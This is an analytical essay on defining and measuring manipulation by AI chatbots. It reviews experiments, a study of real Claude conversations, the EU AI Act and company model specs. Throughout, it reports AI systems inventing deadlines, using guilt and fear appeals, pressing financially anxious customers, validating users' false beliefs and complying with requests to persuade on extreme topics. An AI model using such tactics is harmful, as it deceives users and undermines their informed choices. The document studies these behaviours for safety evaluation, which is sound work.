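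The 12-point difference is the effect of the notes. The 15.3-point rise can't be attributed to the chatbot alone, because no group talked to an honest chatbot or to no chatbot. The researchers steered participants towards topics they had initially rated low, so regression to the mean could account for part of the rise. Regression to the mean should have affected both groups about equally, so the difference between them is more trustworthy than either figure alone. Some participants who saw the notes may still have reported less change because they had guessed what the study was about.

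### Covertness plus a changed belief

These experiments define manipulation partly by covertness and also measure its outcome. The DISARM paper defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them, and measures its effect by the change in the person's belief. *The Hidden Puppet Master* also treats exploiting weaknesses and targeting individuals as signs of manipulation, but doesn't require every sign to be present. The researchers know the objective is hidden because they wrote the model's instructions, which don't appear in a transcript.

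A chatbot can have a hidden objective without using a dishonest technique. Suppose the chatbot in version A of the savings conversation secretly earns a commission on the fund. It still gives accurate reasons and states the risk. If the user moves the money, this could be manipulation under a definition that requires only a hidden objective and a changed action. That definition has some merit, because many users would trust the advice less if they knew about the commission. But a label for dishonest techniques would not apply, and an experimenter who compared this chatbot with one that disclosed its commission might find no difference in what people did.

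That comparison would test covertness directly, by keeping the arguments the same and changing only what the user knows about the objective. The DISARM experiment comes close, since both groups had the same chatbot with the same instructions. But its notes also explained the tactics, and the chatbot could adapt its later replies to users who pushed back. The experiment shows that the notes as a whole helped, but it doesn't show that revealing the objective alone would have been enough.

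### Predicting the change from a transcript

Experiments like these are expensive, so it would be useful to estimate belief change from conversations alone. *The Hidden Puppet Master* tested two ways to do this. In the first, GPT-4o labelled all 1,035 conversations using prompts from earlier research on manipulation and deception. Most of the labels had almost no correlation with how far people's beliefs moved. The exception was a general rating of persuasiveness, but its correlation was only 0.14.

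Four language models then tried to predict each person's final rating from the transcript and the first rating. They did better, with correlations between predicted and actual change of 0.38 to 0.46. The best model was still wrong by 14 points on average, when the typical change was about 16. Adding personal details such as age and personality made little difference for most models. In the DISARM study, users' replies also predicted change only weakly, with a correlation of 0.28 between how often people went along with the chatbot and how far they moved towards its goal.

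Better models might predict more accurately how much a person's answer changed, but some of that change might have happened without the chatbot. In the savings experiment, a model that predicted every change perfectly would identify all 60 people who moved their money after the chat, but it couldn't identify the 20 among them who would otherwise have left it alone.

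## Judging harm to the user's interests

Even if we knew which users moved their savings because of the chatbot, we would not know which of them it harmed. To include harm in a definition of manipulation, we have to decide what to compare the user's situation with, whose standard to apply, when to check, and whether to count losses caused by bad luck. People who make these decisions differently can reach opposite conclusions about the same conversation.

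### Harm compared with what

*Counterfactual harm* (2022) describes the counterfactual comparative account as the most widely accepted definition of harm. This account compares how well off a person is with how well off they would have been if the agent had not acted. The paper favours a more general version that compares the result with what would have happened under a chosen default action or policy, which could be doing nothing.

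Suppose that the user in the savings conversation has £10,000 in an account paying 4% a year, and that the fund falls by 20% in the first year. The size of the harm depends on the comparison:

| Comparison | Harm in version A (accurate reasons) | Harm in version D (invented deadline) |
|---|---|---|
| The user's savings before the chat | £2,000 | £2,000 |
| No chat, and the money stays in the account | £2,400 | £2,400 |
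| No chat, but a friend recommends the same fund a week later | Little or none | Little or none |
| A chatbot that gives accurate reasons for the same fund | None | None if those reasons would have persuaded the user, otherwise £2,400 |

Comparing the outcome with the user's earlier savings is simple but can give the wrong answer. If the fund had gained 1%, the user would have been £100 better off than before the chat but £300 worse off than if they had left the money where it was.

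The last row is awkward for definitions that rely mainly on harm. If the users in versions A and D are the same person, accurate reasons would have persuaded them too, so the invented deadline caused them no financial harm. Most people would still think the chatbot in version D acted worse. The two versions are equal in the other rows. Financial harm therefore can't explain why version D is manipulation and version A isn't, although a definition could require such harm in addition to a technique.

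### By whose standard, and when

There is good reason to judge harm by the user's own goals. A 20% fall in investments is far worse for a user who needs a house deposit next spring than for one saving for a retirement 30 years away. But a chatbot can change those goals. If it convinced a cautious user that safety is for timid people, the loss might be acceptable under the user's new goals. It seems better to use the goals the user had before the conversation, if they were recorded.

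Later regret is easier to ask about, but it depends on a decision's result as well as its quality. The user in version A may regret losing money and still think the decision was sensible. The user in version D may blame the market and never learn that the fund stayed open after midnight. A researcher who relied on regret would have to tell the user the truth about the deadline before asking.

On the day of the conversation, a financial adviser could judge whether the fund suited the user, without waiting to see how it performed. But the adviser might care more about safety than the user does. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) argue in *Who's in Charge?* that people have to discover their own values, and that an AI system can disempower users by substituting its value judgements for theirs. An expert who overrules a user's informed choice risks disempowering the user in a similar way.

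The user's goals can also determine when to check for harm. Someone who needs a deposit next spring has been harmed if the money isn't there then, even if the fund recovers later. Researchers should fix the date in advance so that nobody can choose a date that gives the answer they want.

We could keep luck out of the verdict by judging harm by the odds at the time the user decided. Suppose the fund had a 55% chance of gaining 20% and a 45% chance of losing 20%. If "likely harm" means harm that is more likely than not, the fund doesn't qualify, because a loss was less likely than a gain. If it means expected harm, the fund does qualify, because its average return was 2%, or £200 less than the account would have paid. Under either rule, the verdict doesn't depend on whether the market rises or falls, but it is also the same for versions A and D, because the fund is the same.

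### Signs of harm in real conversations

Sharma and colleagues looked for signs of harm in 1.5 million consumer conversations with Claude, Anthropic's assistant, from one week in December 2025. They used language models to label the conversations and summarise groups of them, which protected users' privacy. Two of the four researchers work at Anthropic.

They studied what they call situational disempowerment and did not label manipulation. A person is disempowered to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgements are not authentically their own, or their actions don't fit their values. This definition is outcome-based, but it doesn't depend on whether the person loses money. A user who moves their savings because of a false deadline is disempowered whether the fund rises or falls. The user in version A had accurate beliefs, so they were not disempowered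 unless the investment went against their values. The definition therefore distinguishes version A from version D, while a test based on financial harm does not.

It also covers much that few people would call manipulation, such as a false belief caused by an honest mistake, or an apology that a user asked the chatbot to write but didn't mean.

Since someone's values are seldom clear from a transcript, Sharma and colleagues mainly labelled each conversation's potential to distort the user's beliefs, value judgements or actions. Each label had four levels, from none to severe. For beliefs, severe cases included confirming a delusion and supplying fabricated information. For actions, a severe rating required the user to hand over many decisions across different areas of life. The researchers also labelled four conditions that might make harm more likely: treating the AI as an authority, emotional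 attachment, dependence and vulnerability.

Severe potential to distort beliefs appeared in 0.076% of conversations, or about 1 in 1,300. Severe potential for the other two kinds of distortion was rarer. About 1 in 300 conversations showed severe vulnerability, such as an acute crisis. Moderate or severe potential of any kind appeared in around 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle, compared with less than 1% of those about software development.

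The researchers then looked for signs of actual harm. Users had apparently adopted distorted beliefs in 0.048% of conversations. In one group of about 50, users had adopted conspiracy theories and other false beliefs, then ended relationships, sent confrontational messages or cancelled subscriptions because of them. Distorted actions appeared in 0.018%. Typically, a user had sent a message that Claude drafted and then expressed regret, in comments such as "it wasn't me". Most of the users with distorted beliefs expressed continued belief, not regret, so a study that relied on regret would have missed them.

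Sharma and colleagues think these rates are probably lower bounds, because people who regret following advice often don't return to the chat to say so. Such cases would indeed be missing, but false flags could also push the rates up. The 0.048% amounts to roughly 720 conversations. If the labelling process wrongly flagged 1 conversation in 5,000, about 300 of the 720 would be errors.

The validation results leave room for such errors. Over 95% of the model's labels were within one level of the human label, but this is a lenient test on a four-level scale. A judge that always answered "mild" would be within one level on every conversation that wasn't severe. In some conversations labelled as treating the AI as an authority, users had actually made the AI call them "Master". The researchers say the study doesn't provide high-precision estimates.

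Claude most often distorted beliefs through sycophantic validation, emphatically agreeing with what the user already thought. Outright fabrication was rare. Users usually sought the validation and built on it. A rater using Akbulut and colleagues' eight cues could easily miss these conversations, since agreeing with a user's theory need not involve guilt, fear or a false promise.

Users' ratings were a poor guide to harm. Sharma and colleagues applied the same labels to more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated with a thumbs up or thumbs down between late 2024 and late 2025. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for any of the three distortions were rated positively more often than average. So were conversations in which the user had apparently adopted a distorted belief. Conversations with signs of distorted actions or value judgements had ratings well below average,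 but this is partly a result of the labelling, which counted expressions of regret among the signs.

People choose whether to rate a conversation, and the data don't show how the same users would have rated a more careful answer. Still, the pattern resembles the one in the shopping experiment by Liang and colleagues, where customers were satisfied until they learned what they had bought. Users who have just adopted a false belief can't easily report it, because they think it is true.

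### Article 5 of the EU AI Act

The EU's AI Act requires a legal judgement about harm from manipulation. According to *Prohibited practices*, a page from the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur, the prohibition in Article 5(1)(a) has applied since 2 February 2025, and applying Article 5 requires a case-by-case assessment. The main aid to interpretation is the European Commission's non-binding *Guidelines on prohibited AI practices established by the AI Act*, published two days after the prohibition took effect.

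The article covers placing an AI system on the market, putting it into service or using it. The table shows one reading of how the article's other conditions apply to the savings conversation.

| Condition | Version A | Version D |
|---|---|---|
| The system uses subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques | No | Yes |
| Their objective or effect is to materially distort behaviour by appreciably impairing the person's ability to make an informed decision | No | Probably |
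| The person makes a decision they would not otherwise have made | Yes | Yes |
| This causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm | Depends on the loss | Depends on the loss |

The Commission interprets the three kinds of technique fairly broadly. Its description of subliminal techniques is close to the definition that Franklin and colleagues had recommended. Deceptive techniques involve presenting false or misleading information with the aim or effect of deceiving people. A technique can also be purposefully manipulative even if no human intended it. The Commission cites Carroll and colleagues, who point out that a system may learn manipulation from its training data. However, the Commission would not count incidental manipulation as purposeful, provided that the company had taken appropriate steps to prevent likely harm.

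The words "objective or effect" let an authority rely on either a technique's aim or its effect. But the article also requires that the technique cause a decision, so the conversation in version B, where the user ignores the deadline, probably wouldn't be enough on its own to break the rule. The same chatbot could still break it through conversations with users who believed the deadline.

Impaired judgement and a changed decision are separate requirements. If a user was misled about the deadline but had already decided to buy the fund, the case would meet only the first. Proving what one person would otherwise have done is very hard, as the experiments on belief change show. The European Commission requires a "plausible causal link" between the technique, the distorted behaviour and the harm, which seems less demanding than proof.

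Harm need only be reasonably likely, so an authority can act before the market falls, and even version C could be covered. The harm can also be to someone other than the user. If the user in version D passed the false deadline on to their parents, who then lost their pensions, the parents' losses could count. A definition based only on the user's interests would exclude those losses.

The article's definition is mixed, although Akbulut and colleagues describe it as mainly outcome-based. The harm condition separates it from a general ban on manipulation, but the article also requires a prohibited technique. The chatbot in version A used none, so the article would not cover that case even if the user suffered a ruinous loss.

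The Commission says that authorities should interpret the prohibition narrowly, partly because it carries the Act's highest fines, which can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A researcher doesn't have this reason to be cautious and could reasonably label many conversations manipulative that no authority would punish. The Act also exempts research and testing before a system reaches the market, so a developer can study deceptive techniques in the laboratory, but the exemption doesn't cover tests in real-world conditions.

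The EU's voluntary General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, from July 2025, lists harmful manipulation among the systemic risks that its signatories should assess. This category covers the strategic distortion of beliefs or behaviour in large populations or among high-stakes decision-makers, so harm to one user's savings would fall far outside it.

### A threshold for severe harm

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) also covers large-scale manipulation. It sets capability thresholds at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm unless the company took precautions. Google DeepMind (2025) added a threshold for harmful manipulation in September 2025, and version 3.1 of the framework, from April 2026, still describes that threshold as exploratory.

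A model reaches this threshold if its manipulative capabilities are sufficient to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior" in identified high-stakes contexts, and if this would reasonably result in additional expected harm at a severe scale. "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI, and "expected" means that the judgment doesn't depend on luck. The definition doesn't specify any techniques or whose standard of harm applies.

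Version 3.1 also introduced lower thresholds for harm that is significant but not severe. These cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, as well as risks from AI research and misaligned models, but not manipulation. A model that talked many people into modest losses might therefore not reach any threshold in the framework.

Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025) describes how the company tested a model against the threshold. The company began its threat modelling with El-Sayed and colleagues' distinction between process harm and outcome harm, then focused on outcome harm because the framework is about capabilities. It measured both propensity and efficacy but relied mainly on efficacy.

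The efficacy study had 610 participants. Some talked to a model that had a list of manipulative techniques it could use and instructions to persuade them of a position. Others read flashcards with common arguments. The researchers measured changes in opinion and willingness to donate to a relevant cause or sign a petition. On most measures, Gemini 3 Pro had a significantly greater effect than the flashcards. It did not differ significantly from its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, and its results were not close to the alert threshold, which is meant to give warning before a model reaches the main threshold.

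The comparison with the older model is weaker evidence than it sounds, because a study of this size could easily miss a small difference. If one model changed the minds of 30% of people and the other 35%, a researcher would need about 1,400 people per model for an 80% chance of detecting the difference. The report's description of the test also gives no figure for the alert threshold, so outsiders can't tell how far below it the results were.

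Even a precise estimate would not establish severe harm. Signing a petition during an online study is a low-stakes decision, and participants knew they were taking part in research. We would also need to know whether the effect lasts, whether it carries over to high-stakes decisions, how many people a malicious user could reach, and what that user could have achieved without the model. Scale can matter more than the strength of the effect. A model that changed the minds of 1% of ten million people would affect 100,000, while one that changed the minds of 10% of a thousand people would affect only 100.

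A rater doesn't need to consider any of this to decide whether a reply invents a deadline. One reply can be enough for a "yes", but it is almost no evidence of whether the model reaches the threshold. A model that never manipulates anyone unprompted could still reach it if it were very effective when a malicious user directed it, while a model that often tries clumsy guilt trips could stay well below it. Google DeepMind found that Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative cues more often than Gemini 2.5 Pro, whether or not it was instructed to persuade, but saw no evidence that this made it more effective.

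The risk of misuse also depends on whether a model will do what a malicious user asks. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics* (Kowal, Timm and colleagues, 2026) found that Gemini 3 Pro complied with almost any request to persuade people on harmful topics such as radicalisation, even when the request made no attempt to get around its safeguards. OpenAI's and Anthropic's models almost never complied on extreme topics. The external testers in Google DeepMind's report used about 75,000 prompts on subjects including extremism and found a low rate of overtly harmful responses. The two groups may have counted different things, since a persuasive essay for an extreme cause can be calm and polite and so may not seem overtly harmful. Neither result shows whether anyone would have been persuaded.

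## Counting techniques and effects in the same conversations

Counting manipulative cues takes much less work than running an experiment on people, so a count that predicted the effect would be useful. Akbulut and colleagues (2026) measured both in the same conversations. Propensity is the share of a model's responses that contain at least one of the eight cues. Efficacy is how much more often people change a belief or take an action after talking to the model than people in a comparison group do.

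### Nine experiments with three conditions

The study had 10,101 participants and consisted of nine experiments, covering public policy, finance and health in the United Kingdom, the United States and India. The model was Gemini 3 Pro. The researchers randomly assigned about a third of the participants to each of three conditions:

- Under explicit steering, the model had instructions to argue for one side and to use manipulative cues.
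- Under non-explicit steering, the model had instructions to argue for one side, and the instructions did not mention manipulation.
- In the comparison group, participants read six flip cards that argued for one side.

One kind of steering represents the threat of an operator who sets out to manipulate users, and the other represents the threat of an operator who only gives the model a goal, in a prompt that may look harmless.

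In the policy experiments, participants considered one of three proposals for their country, such as letting American police use live facial recognition in public. In finance, they divided money between a stable fund and a risky one. In health, they chose between two invented supplements for sleep, digestion or inflammation, one that worked faster or better and one with fewer risks.

The researchers recorded four outcomes:

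- Strengthened belief: the participant started out neutral or on the side the model or cards argued for, and moved at least half of the remaining distance towards that end of the scale.
- Flipped belief: the participant started on the other side and crossed the midpoint.
- In-principle commitment: the participant agreed to sign a petition, or to consult a financial or health adviser.
- Monetary commitment: the participant gave up some bonus money to donate to a non-profit or try the supplement, or staked it on their investment plan.

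The non-profits, funds and supplements did not exist, but participants didn't know that when they decided what to do with their bonus.

The thresholds for belief change are coarse. A participant who moves from 49 to 51 counts as having flipped, while one who moves from 10 to 49 does not, despite the much larger change. Sorting people into "changed" and "unchanged" discards information and makes small differences between conditions harder to detect.

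The action measures have a different problem. The petition and the non-profit always matched the participant's final view, and the bonus went into whichever investment plan the participant had settled on. Someone who rejected the model's arguments could therefore still sign a petition for the opposite side. The paper defines these actions as aligned with the model's goal, so it is unclear how the researchers counted such people. If the researchers included them, the measure partly reflects how willing people were to act on any opinion.

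### Effects compared with the cards

The table gives odds ratios relative to the flip cards, with 95% confidence intervals. A value of 1 means the model and the cards did equally well.

| Domain and outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering |
|---|---|---|
| Policy: strengthened belief | 1.46 (1.17–1.81) | 1.39 (1.12–1.73) |
| Policy: flipped belief | 2.10 (1.64–2.69) | 1.83 (1.43–2.35) |
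| Policy: in-principle commitment | 1.34 (1.13–1.58) | 1.25 (1.06–1.48) |
| Policy: monetary commitment | 1.25 (0.99–1.58) | 1.25 (0.98–1.58) |
| Finance: strengthened belief | 4.76 (3.65–6.21) | 3.53 (2.71–4.61) |
| Finance: flipped belief | 3.44 (2.63–4.51) | 3.05 (2.33–3.98) |
| Finance: in-principle commitment | 1.20 (0.96–1.49) | 1.16 (0.93–1.45) |
| Finance: monetary commitment | 1.52 (1.28–1.81) | 1.38 (1.16–1.63) |
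| Health: strengthened belief | 1.04 (0.82–1.32) | 0.73 (0.58–0.93) |
| Health: flipped belief | 1.42 (1.11–1.82) | 0.79 (0.62–1.02) |
| Health: in-principle commitment | 1.07 (0.87–1.32) | 1.05 (0.85–1.29) |
| Health: monetary commitment | 1.16 (0.87–1.53) | 1.02 (0.77–1.36) |

The model generally changed beliefs more than actions. In finance, for example, 65% of people who initially disagreed with an explicitly steered model switched sides, compared with 35% of those who read cards. The share who asked to see a financial adviser was 20% with the model and 17% with the cards.

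King reports that the model was least effective at manipulating people on health, but this is relative to the cards, and the health cards were unusually persuasive. Beliefs strengthened in 58% of eligible participants given the health cards, compared with 47% in policy and 17% in finance. With the explicitly steered model, the shares were 59% in health, 56% in policy and 49% in finance, so health still had the highest share. These raw shares don't measure the model's effect, but they show that much of the gap between the odds ratios for finance (4.76) and health (1.04) comes from the cards.

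Akbulut and colleagues acknowledge this and suggest that the cards' framing may be responsible. Participants were told that the health cards were reviews from focus groups, which may be more appealing than the analysts' views on the finance cards. They also suspect that the model's safeguards on health topics made it less engaging. Participants in the health experiments found it more repetitive, less knowledgeable and less helpful than participants in the other domains did.

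Of 24 comparisons between India and the other two countries, 22 were statistically significant. Indian participants were more likely to commit to an action in policy and health, even though their beliefs strengthened less often. Because these tests pooled the conditions, they show that people in the three countries respond differently to this kind of study, but not whether the model's effect differed by country.

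### Three times as many cues

In the policy experiments, an LLM judge found cues in 30.3% of the model's responses under explicit steering and 8.8% under non-explicit steering, so the instruction to manipulate more than tripled the rate. Errors by the judge are unlikely to explain such a large gap. If the judge wrongly flagged a similar share of responses without cues in both conditions, the true ratio would be larger.

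The effects on people were much closer together:

| Policy outcome | Explicit steering | Non-explicit steering | Flip cards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Responses with a cue | 30.3% | 8.8% | Not measured |
| Strengthened belief | 56% | 55% | 47% |
| Flipped belief | 49% | 46% | 31% |
| In-principle commitment | 40% | 39% | 34% |
| Monetary commitment | 15% | 15% | 12% |

None of the four differences between the two kinds of steering was significant. The largest was for flipped beliefs, where the model's advantage over the cards rose from about 14 percentage points to about 18. If the effect had grown in proportion to the number of cues, the advantage would have been close to 50 points.

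However, explicit and non-explicit steering may still differ in effect, even though the observed difference isn't significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference in flipped beliefs runs from about 3 percentage points in favour of non-explicit steering to about 9 points in favour of explicit steering. Only about 500 people in each condition could have flipped. To have an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 3.4 points, the size observed, the researchers would have needed about 3,400 such people per condition.

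Explicit steering also had the higher rate in all 12 combinations of domain and outcome, though some differences were trivial. The outcomes overlap, because the same person can flip and then sign a petition, so this is weaker evidence than 12 separate experiments would be. It still suggests that explicit steering slightly raised the rates. The policy results rule out a large effect from tripling the cues in these conversations, but not a small one.

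The instruction to manipulate may also have changed more than the number of cues. A response with two sentences on guilt has less room for evidence, and in Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments, persuaders who made more factual claims were more persuasive. A cue could therefore have some effect but leave the response's total effect unchanged because it replaced an equally effective argument.

Participants barely noticed the extra cues. On a five-point scale, they rated the policy model's balance 3.70 under non-explicit steering and 3.50 under explicit steering, and its helpfulness 4.25 and 4.24, respectively.

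### The exceptions outside public policy

Explicit steering had a significantly larger effect than non-explicit steering on some outcomes in finance and health. In finance, it strengthened beliefs in 49% of eligible cases, compared with 42% for non-explicit steering. In health, it flipped beliefs in 55% of cases, compared with 41%. An appendix also marks the difference in strengthened beliefs in health (59% compared with 50%) as significant, though the main text doesn't discuss it.

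Cues may have caused these differences, but the study can't show this because the researchers counted cues only in the policy conversations. The policy rates may not apply elsewhere. *Manipulation Is Task-Dependent* (2026), an evaluation of several models in different settings, found that the models' manipulation rankings did not carry over from one task to another. The safeguards might also have blocked some cues in the health conversations that the model used freely when discussing policy.

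Another possible explanation for the health results is that the explicitly steered model was more persuasive because it was better to talk to. Participants rated its knowledge at 3.32 out of 5, against 2.78 for the other version, and found it more helpful and less repetitive. But they gave these ratings after the conversation, and people may think more highly of a chatbot once it has convinced them, so the ratings can't show whether this explanation is right.

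### Individual cues

A total can hide differences between cues, so Akbulut and colleagues also checked whether people changed their beliefs or behaviour more often in conversations that contained a particular cue. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in belief and behaviour. Othering and maligning, and raising doubt about a person's environment, were associated with more belief change. These results include a correction to a data-filtering error in the original version of the paper.

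If the correlations reflected real effects, they could explain why the two kinds of steering did about equally well. Explicit steering would have added some cues that helped and others that backfired. Fear appeals, othering and guilt appeals were the three most common cues in every condition, so both kinds of cue appeared often.

But some of the correlations may be due to chance. Eight cues and four outcomes make 32 possible tests. At the usual 5% threshold, one or two would come out significant even if no cue had any effect. The researchers ran fewer tests because they left out rare cues, but they did not correct for the number they ran. They present the analysis as exploratory.

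A more serious problem is that the model chose when to use each cue. Suppose that it turns to guilt mainly when a user resists. In this invented example, 60% of open-minded users change their minds and 20% of resistant users do, regardless of whether the model appeals to guilt:

| | Open-minded users who changed | Resistant users who changed | All users who changed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guilt appeal | 6 of 10 | 8 of 40 | 14 of 50 (28%) |
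| No guilt appeal | 24 of 40 | 2 of 10 | 26 of 50 (52%) |

Guilt appeals have no effect on anyone here, yet people who received one changed their minds about half as often as people who didn't. The correlation would still have been negative if guilt had persuaded a few more of the resistant users, so a cue that works can also be negatively correlated with persuasion.

There is good evidence that models vary their pressure from one user to another. In *The Customer Never Sees the Goal*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested 15 models as company chat assistants with instructions to promote an option that the model would not normally recommend. They wrote customer messages in pairs that differed by one sentence, such as "Money is extremely tight for me right now" versus "Money is not an issue for me right now". In one example, an assistant told a customer to take a $150 travel voucher instead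 of a $420 refund and gave the customer's lack of money as the reason.

Across the nine open-source models, the instruction increased the share of replies that used the customer's situation as leverage, and the increase was 10.4 percentage points larger when the customer was short of money than when they weren't. For customers who said they were anxious, the difference was 6.7 points. Customers who admitted to knowing little about the subject received slightly less of this pressure than those who claimed to know a lot. Jiang and colleagues had no real customers, so they could not measure whether the pressure worked, and none of the open-source models is Gemini 3 Pro. If a researcher did find that pressure went with success in such conversations, they would have to check whether people who are anxious or short of money are easier to persuade even without pressure.

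The topic could also produce a misleading correlation. One of the Indian policy questions was whether to replace farm subsidies with cash payments. Even the static cards in favour blamed middlemen for diverting fertiliser, so a model arguing for the reform would have an obvious group to malign. If people were also easy to persuade about farm subsidies, maligning would correlate with belief change whether or not it contributed to it.

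King says the results suggest that certain tactics "may be more likely to result in harmful outcomes" and that more research is needed. More research is certainly needed, but the claim about harm goes somewhat further than the data. The experiments linked tactics to changed beliefs and actions but did not measure whether anyone ended up worse off.

### The missing honest chatbot

The study has no condition in which a chatbot argued just as hard for the same side without manipulative cues. Non-explicit steering comes closest, but some of its responses contained cues. The cards are not a clean comparison either, because they were static and one-sided, and some used strong language. One card against classifying Indian gig workers as employees contained a warning that prices would "skyrocket" and the sector would collapse, which a rater might well label an appeal to fear.

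We therefore can't tell how much of the model's advantage over the cards came from manipulation. Much of it probably came from ordinary conversation, such as answering participants' questions. Over 90% of responses under non-explicit steering contained none of the eight cues, yet this version of the model still flipped far more policy beliefs than the cards did. It may also have misled people in ways the cue list doesn't cover, for example by leaving out inconvenient facts. The paper's term "persuasive efficacy" fits these results better than "manipulative efficacy", the label on its main chart.

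In *The AI's Poker Face*, 616 participants either talked aloud with a model that argued that feminism had gone too far or not far enough, talked with a model that took no side, or recorded their own views without a model. The last two groups help separate the effect of advocacy from that of conversation, but they can't separate the effect of manipulation from that of honest advocacy. To do that, researchers would have to randomise the technique itself. For instance, the model could give everyone the same reasons and add a guilt appeal for a randomly chosen half, so that the model no longer decides who receives the appeal.

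### What a count can predict

Google DeepMind has released the materials for repeating the study, but no independent replication seems to have appeared by October 2026. Two other experiments, the closest available tests, also found a weak link between techniques and effects.

The closest parallel is the experiment by Sabour and colleagues, where giving a list of tactics to an assistant with a hidden goal made it no more effective. Like the comparison between the two kinds of steering, this is evidence that telling a model to manipulate adds little, but it is weaker evidence that manipulation itself adds little.

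*The Hidden Puppet Master* avoids that difficulty by labelling the conversations themselves, and most of its labels barely correlated with belief change. But this analysis measured the size of each change and ignored its direction. Someone who moved 15 points away from the model's goal counted the same as someone who moved 15 points towards it, so the analysis could have missed a technique that made people more likely to move towards the goal. The general rating of persuasiveness was the only label that predicted the size of the change, and its correlation with belief change was only about 0.10 when direction was included.

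These results suggest that a simple cue count would not give early warning of how much a model will influence people. The model changed almost as many minds when it used cues in 8.8% of its responses as when it used them in 30.3%, so a low count is not reassuring. Nor does a high count show that a model is unusually persuasive.

With simulated users, the judge found cues in 64.5% of responses under explicit steering and 22.3% under non-explicit steering, more than twice the rates with real people. Akbulut and colleagues attribute this to differences in how real and simulated participants behave. Two of their four simulated personas were told to resist or challenge the model, which may have led it to apply more pressure. The researchers could also give the model more adversarial instructions when no real person would read its replies. A developer who relied on simulations could therefore misjudge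 both how often people will encounter these techniques and how the techniques affect them.

A count might predict better if researchers weighted each cue by its effect in a randomised experiment and took the topic and the user into account. Nobody has yet measured those weights for the eight cues, and the policy correlations are too uncertain to use for estimating them. The results also barely test El-Sayed and colleagues' double-impact argument that reducing manipulation would prevent many harmful outcomes, because the study measured only how many people changed their minds. A cue could leave that number almost the same and still lead people to worse decisions.

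## Writing the rule for raters and for training

One definition of manipulation won't work for both raters and people who investigate complaints, because people will guess when they have to apply a condition they can't check. A rater comparing two chatbot replies usually has a few minutes and no way to find out what the user did next, while an investigator may have the user's bank statements.

### Matching the definition to the use

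Raters who compare pairs of replies for training can apply only a mechanism-based definition, because they see just the conversation so far, the two replies and any facts the developer gives them. They will miss steering that builds up over later replies, and they can't see whether the chatbot's owner earns a commission. Raters also need a way to mark both replies as unacceptable. Otherwise, if both replies invent a deadline, the rater has to choose one, and training then makes replies like it more likely.

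A developer testing a model before release can use both a definition based on technique, to measure propensity, and one based on changed beliefs or actions, to measure efficacy. The first requires many conversations and a validated judge, and the second requires an experiment with a comparison group. Consumer Reports, the American consumer organisation, has published principles for AI products that give financial guidance, and one is that users who express optimism should not get more favourable projections. A tester could check this with matched prompts, asking about the same fund as an optimist and as a pessimist and comparing the forecasts. These pre-release tests miss what happens to real users later, and Google DeepMind cautions that behaviour in its controlled study does not necessarily predict behaviour in the real world.

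An investigator looking into one user's complaint can apply a mixed definition, because the decision and at least some of its results have already happened. The evidence might include the full chat history, the fund's terms and the user's account. The investigator could also rerun the conversation many times to see how often the chatbot invents the deadline, but still won't know for certain what this user would have done otherwise. A second person should label the techniques before learning the outcome.

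Complaints come only from people who think something went wrong. In Sharma and colleagues' study of real conversations, most users who had adopted distorted beliefs still held them, so they would have seen no reason to complain. A company that waited for complaints would hear about version D of the savings conversation but probably not about versions B and C, where the user lost nothing.

For legal compliance, the company has to apply the mixed definition in Article 5 of the EU's AI Act. The evidence includes the company's records of what it tested and what it did to prevent manipulation. This definition requires significant harm, so it probably doesn't cover an invented deadline that costs a user £10. A company can therefore comply with Article 5 and still have a manipulative chatbot.

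Consumer Reports uses a condition about gain instead of harm. Under its principle, a financial product should not use psychological techniques, nudges or cognitive biases to influence people's decisions "in ways that benefit the entity or third parties". This is easier to apply than a condition about the user's interests, because gains such as commissions appear in the company's accounts. But it would not cover a chatbot that had learned from its training data to guilt-trip users and did so without benefiting anyone.

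### What OpenAI and Anthropic ask of their models

Both companies publish long documents on how their models should behave. OpenAI describes its Model Spec as a target for training and evaluation, and does not claim that its models already meet it.

The first version of OpenAI's Model Spec, from May 2024, described what to avoid by its effect. *Introducing the Model Spec* lists "Don't try to change anyone's mind" as one of the default behaviours. Taken literally, this would rule out the accurate reasons in version A of the savings conversation, since the chatbot gives them to get the user to move the money.

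By October 2025, OpenAI had a narrower rule in its *Model Spec* (2025), under which the assistant must never steer a user "in pursuit of an agenda of its own". Steering could include psychological manipulation, concealing relevant facts, selective emphasis, or refusing to discuss controversial topics. If a user writes that taxes are bad and asks the model to change their mind, the model should now make the case for taxes. But OpenAI kept the older idea in its explanation of the rule, where it wants the assistant to support users "without attempting to influence or constrain their conclusions".

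The October rule depends mainly on the model's aim, which a rater cannot see. It also barely covers a chatbot that pursues someone else's agenda, such as a bank's. A separate rule about lying covers some of these cases. The model must not covertly pursue goals that materially influence its content "without disclosure and consent at the relevant authority level", unless explicitly instructed to. But that level can be the developer (the business that builds a product on the model), so the user may never learn of the goal. OpenAI adds that some forms of intentional deception by developers break its usage policies.

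OpenAI has since revised the Model Spec. Its *Model Release Notes* summarise updates from December 2025 and August 2026, which dealt mainly with teenagers, false premises and clarity about what models can do. The summaries mention no change to the rule about agendas.

Anthropic's *Claude's Constitution* (January 2026) has two definitions of manipulation. The first limits what operators, the businesses that deploy Claude, can make it do. Whatever the operator's instructions, Claude should by default never "psychologically manipulate users against their own interests", for example by creating false urgency, exploiting emotions or issuing threats. This definition is mixed because it names techniques and refers to the user's interests.

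The second definition, in a passage on honesty, describes manipulation as trying to influence someone through "illegitimate means that bypass their rational agency". This is mechanism-based and does not mention harm. The two definitions could lead to different conclusions about a chatbot that acted like Barnhill's flirting nurse. It would be manipulating the patient under the second definition but might not be under the first, because the medicine is good for him. The definitions differ less over an invented deadline that makes the user richer, because Anthropic separately tells Claude not to deceive people.

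| Phrase | Where it appears | What it names |
|---|---|---|
| "Don't try to change anyone's mind" | Model Spec, May 2024 | An effect (changed belief) |
| "an agenda of its own" | Model Spec, October 2025 | An aim |
| "concealment of relevant facts" | Model Spec, October 2025 | A technique |
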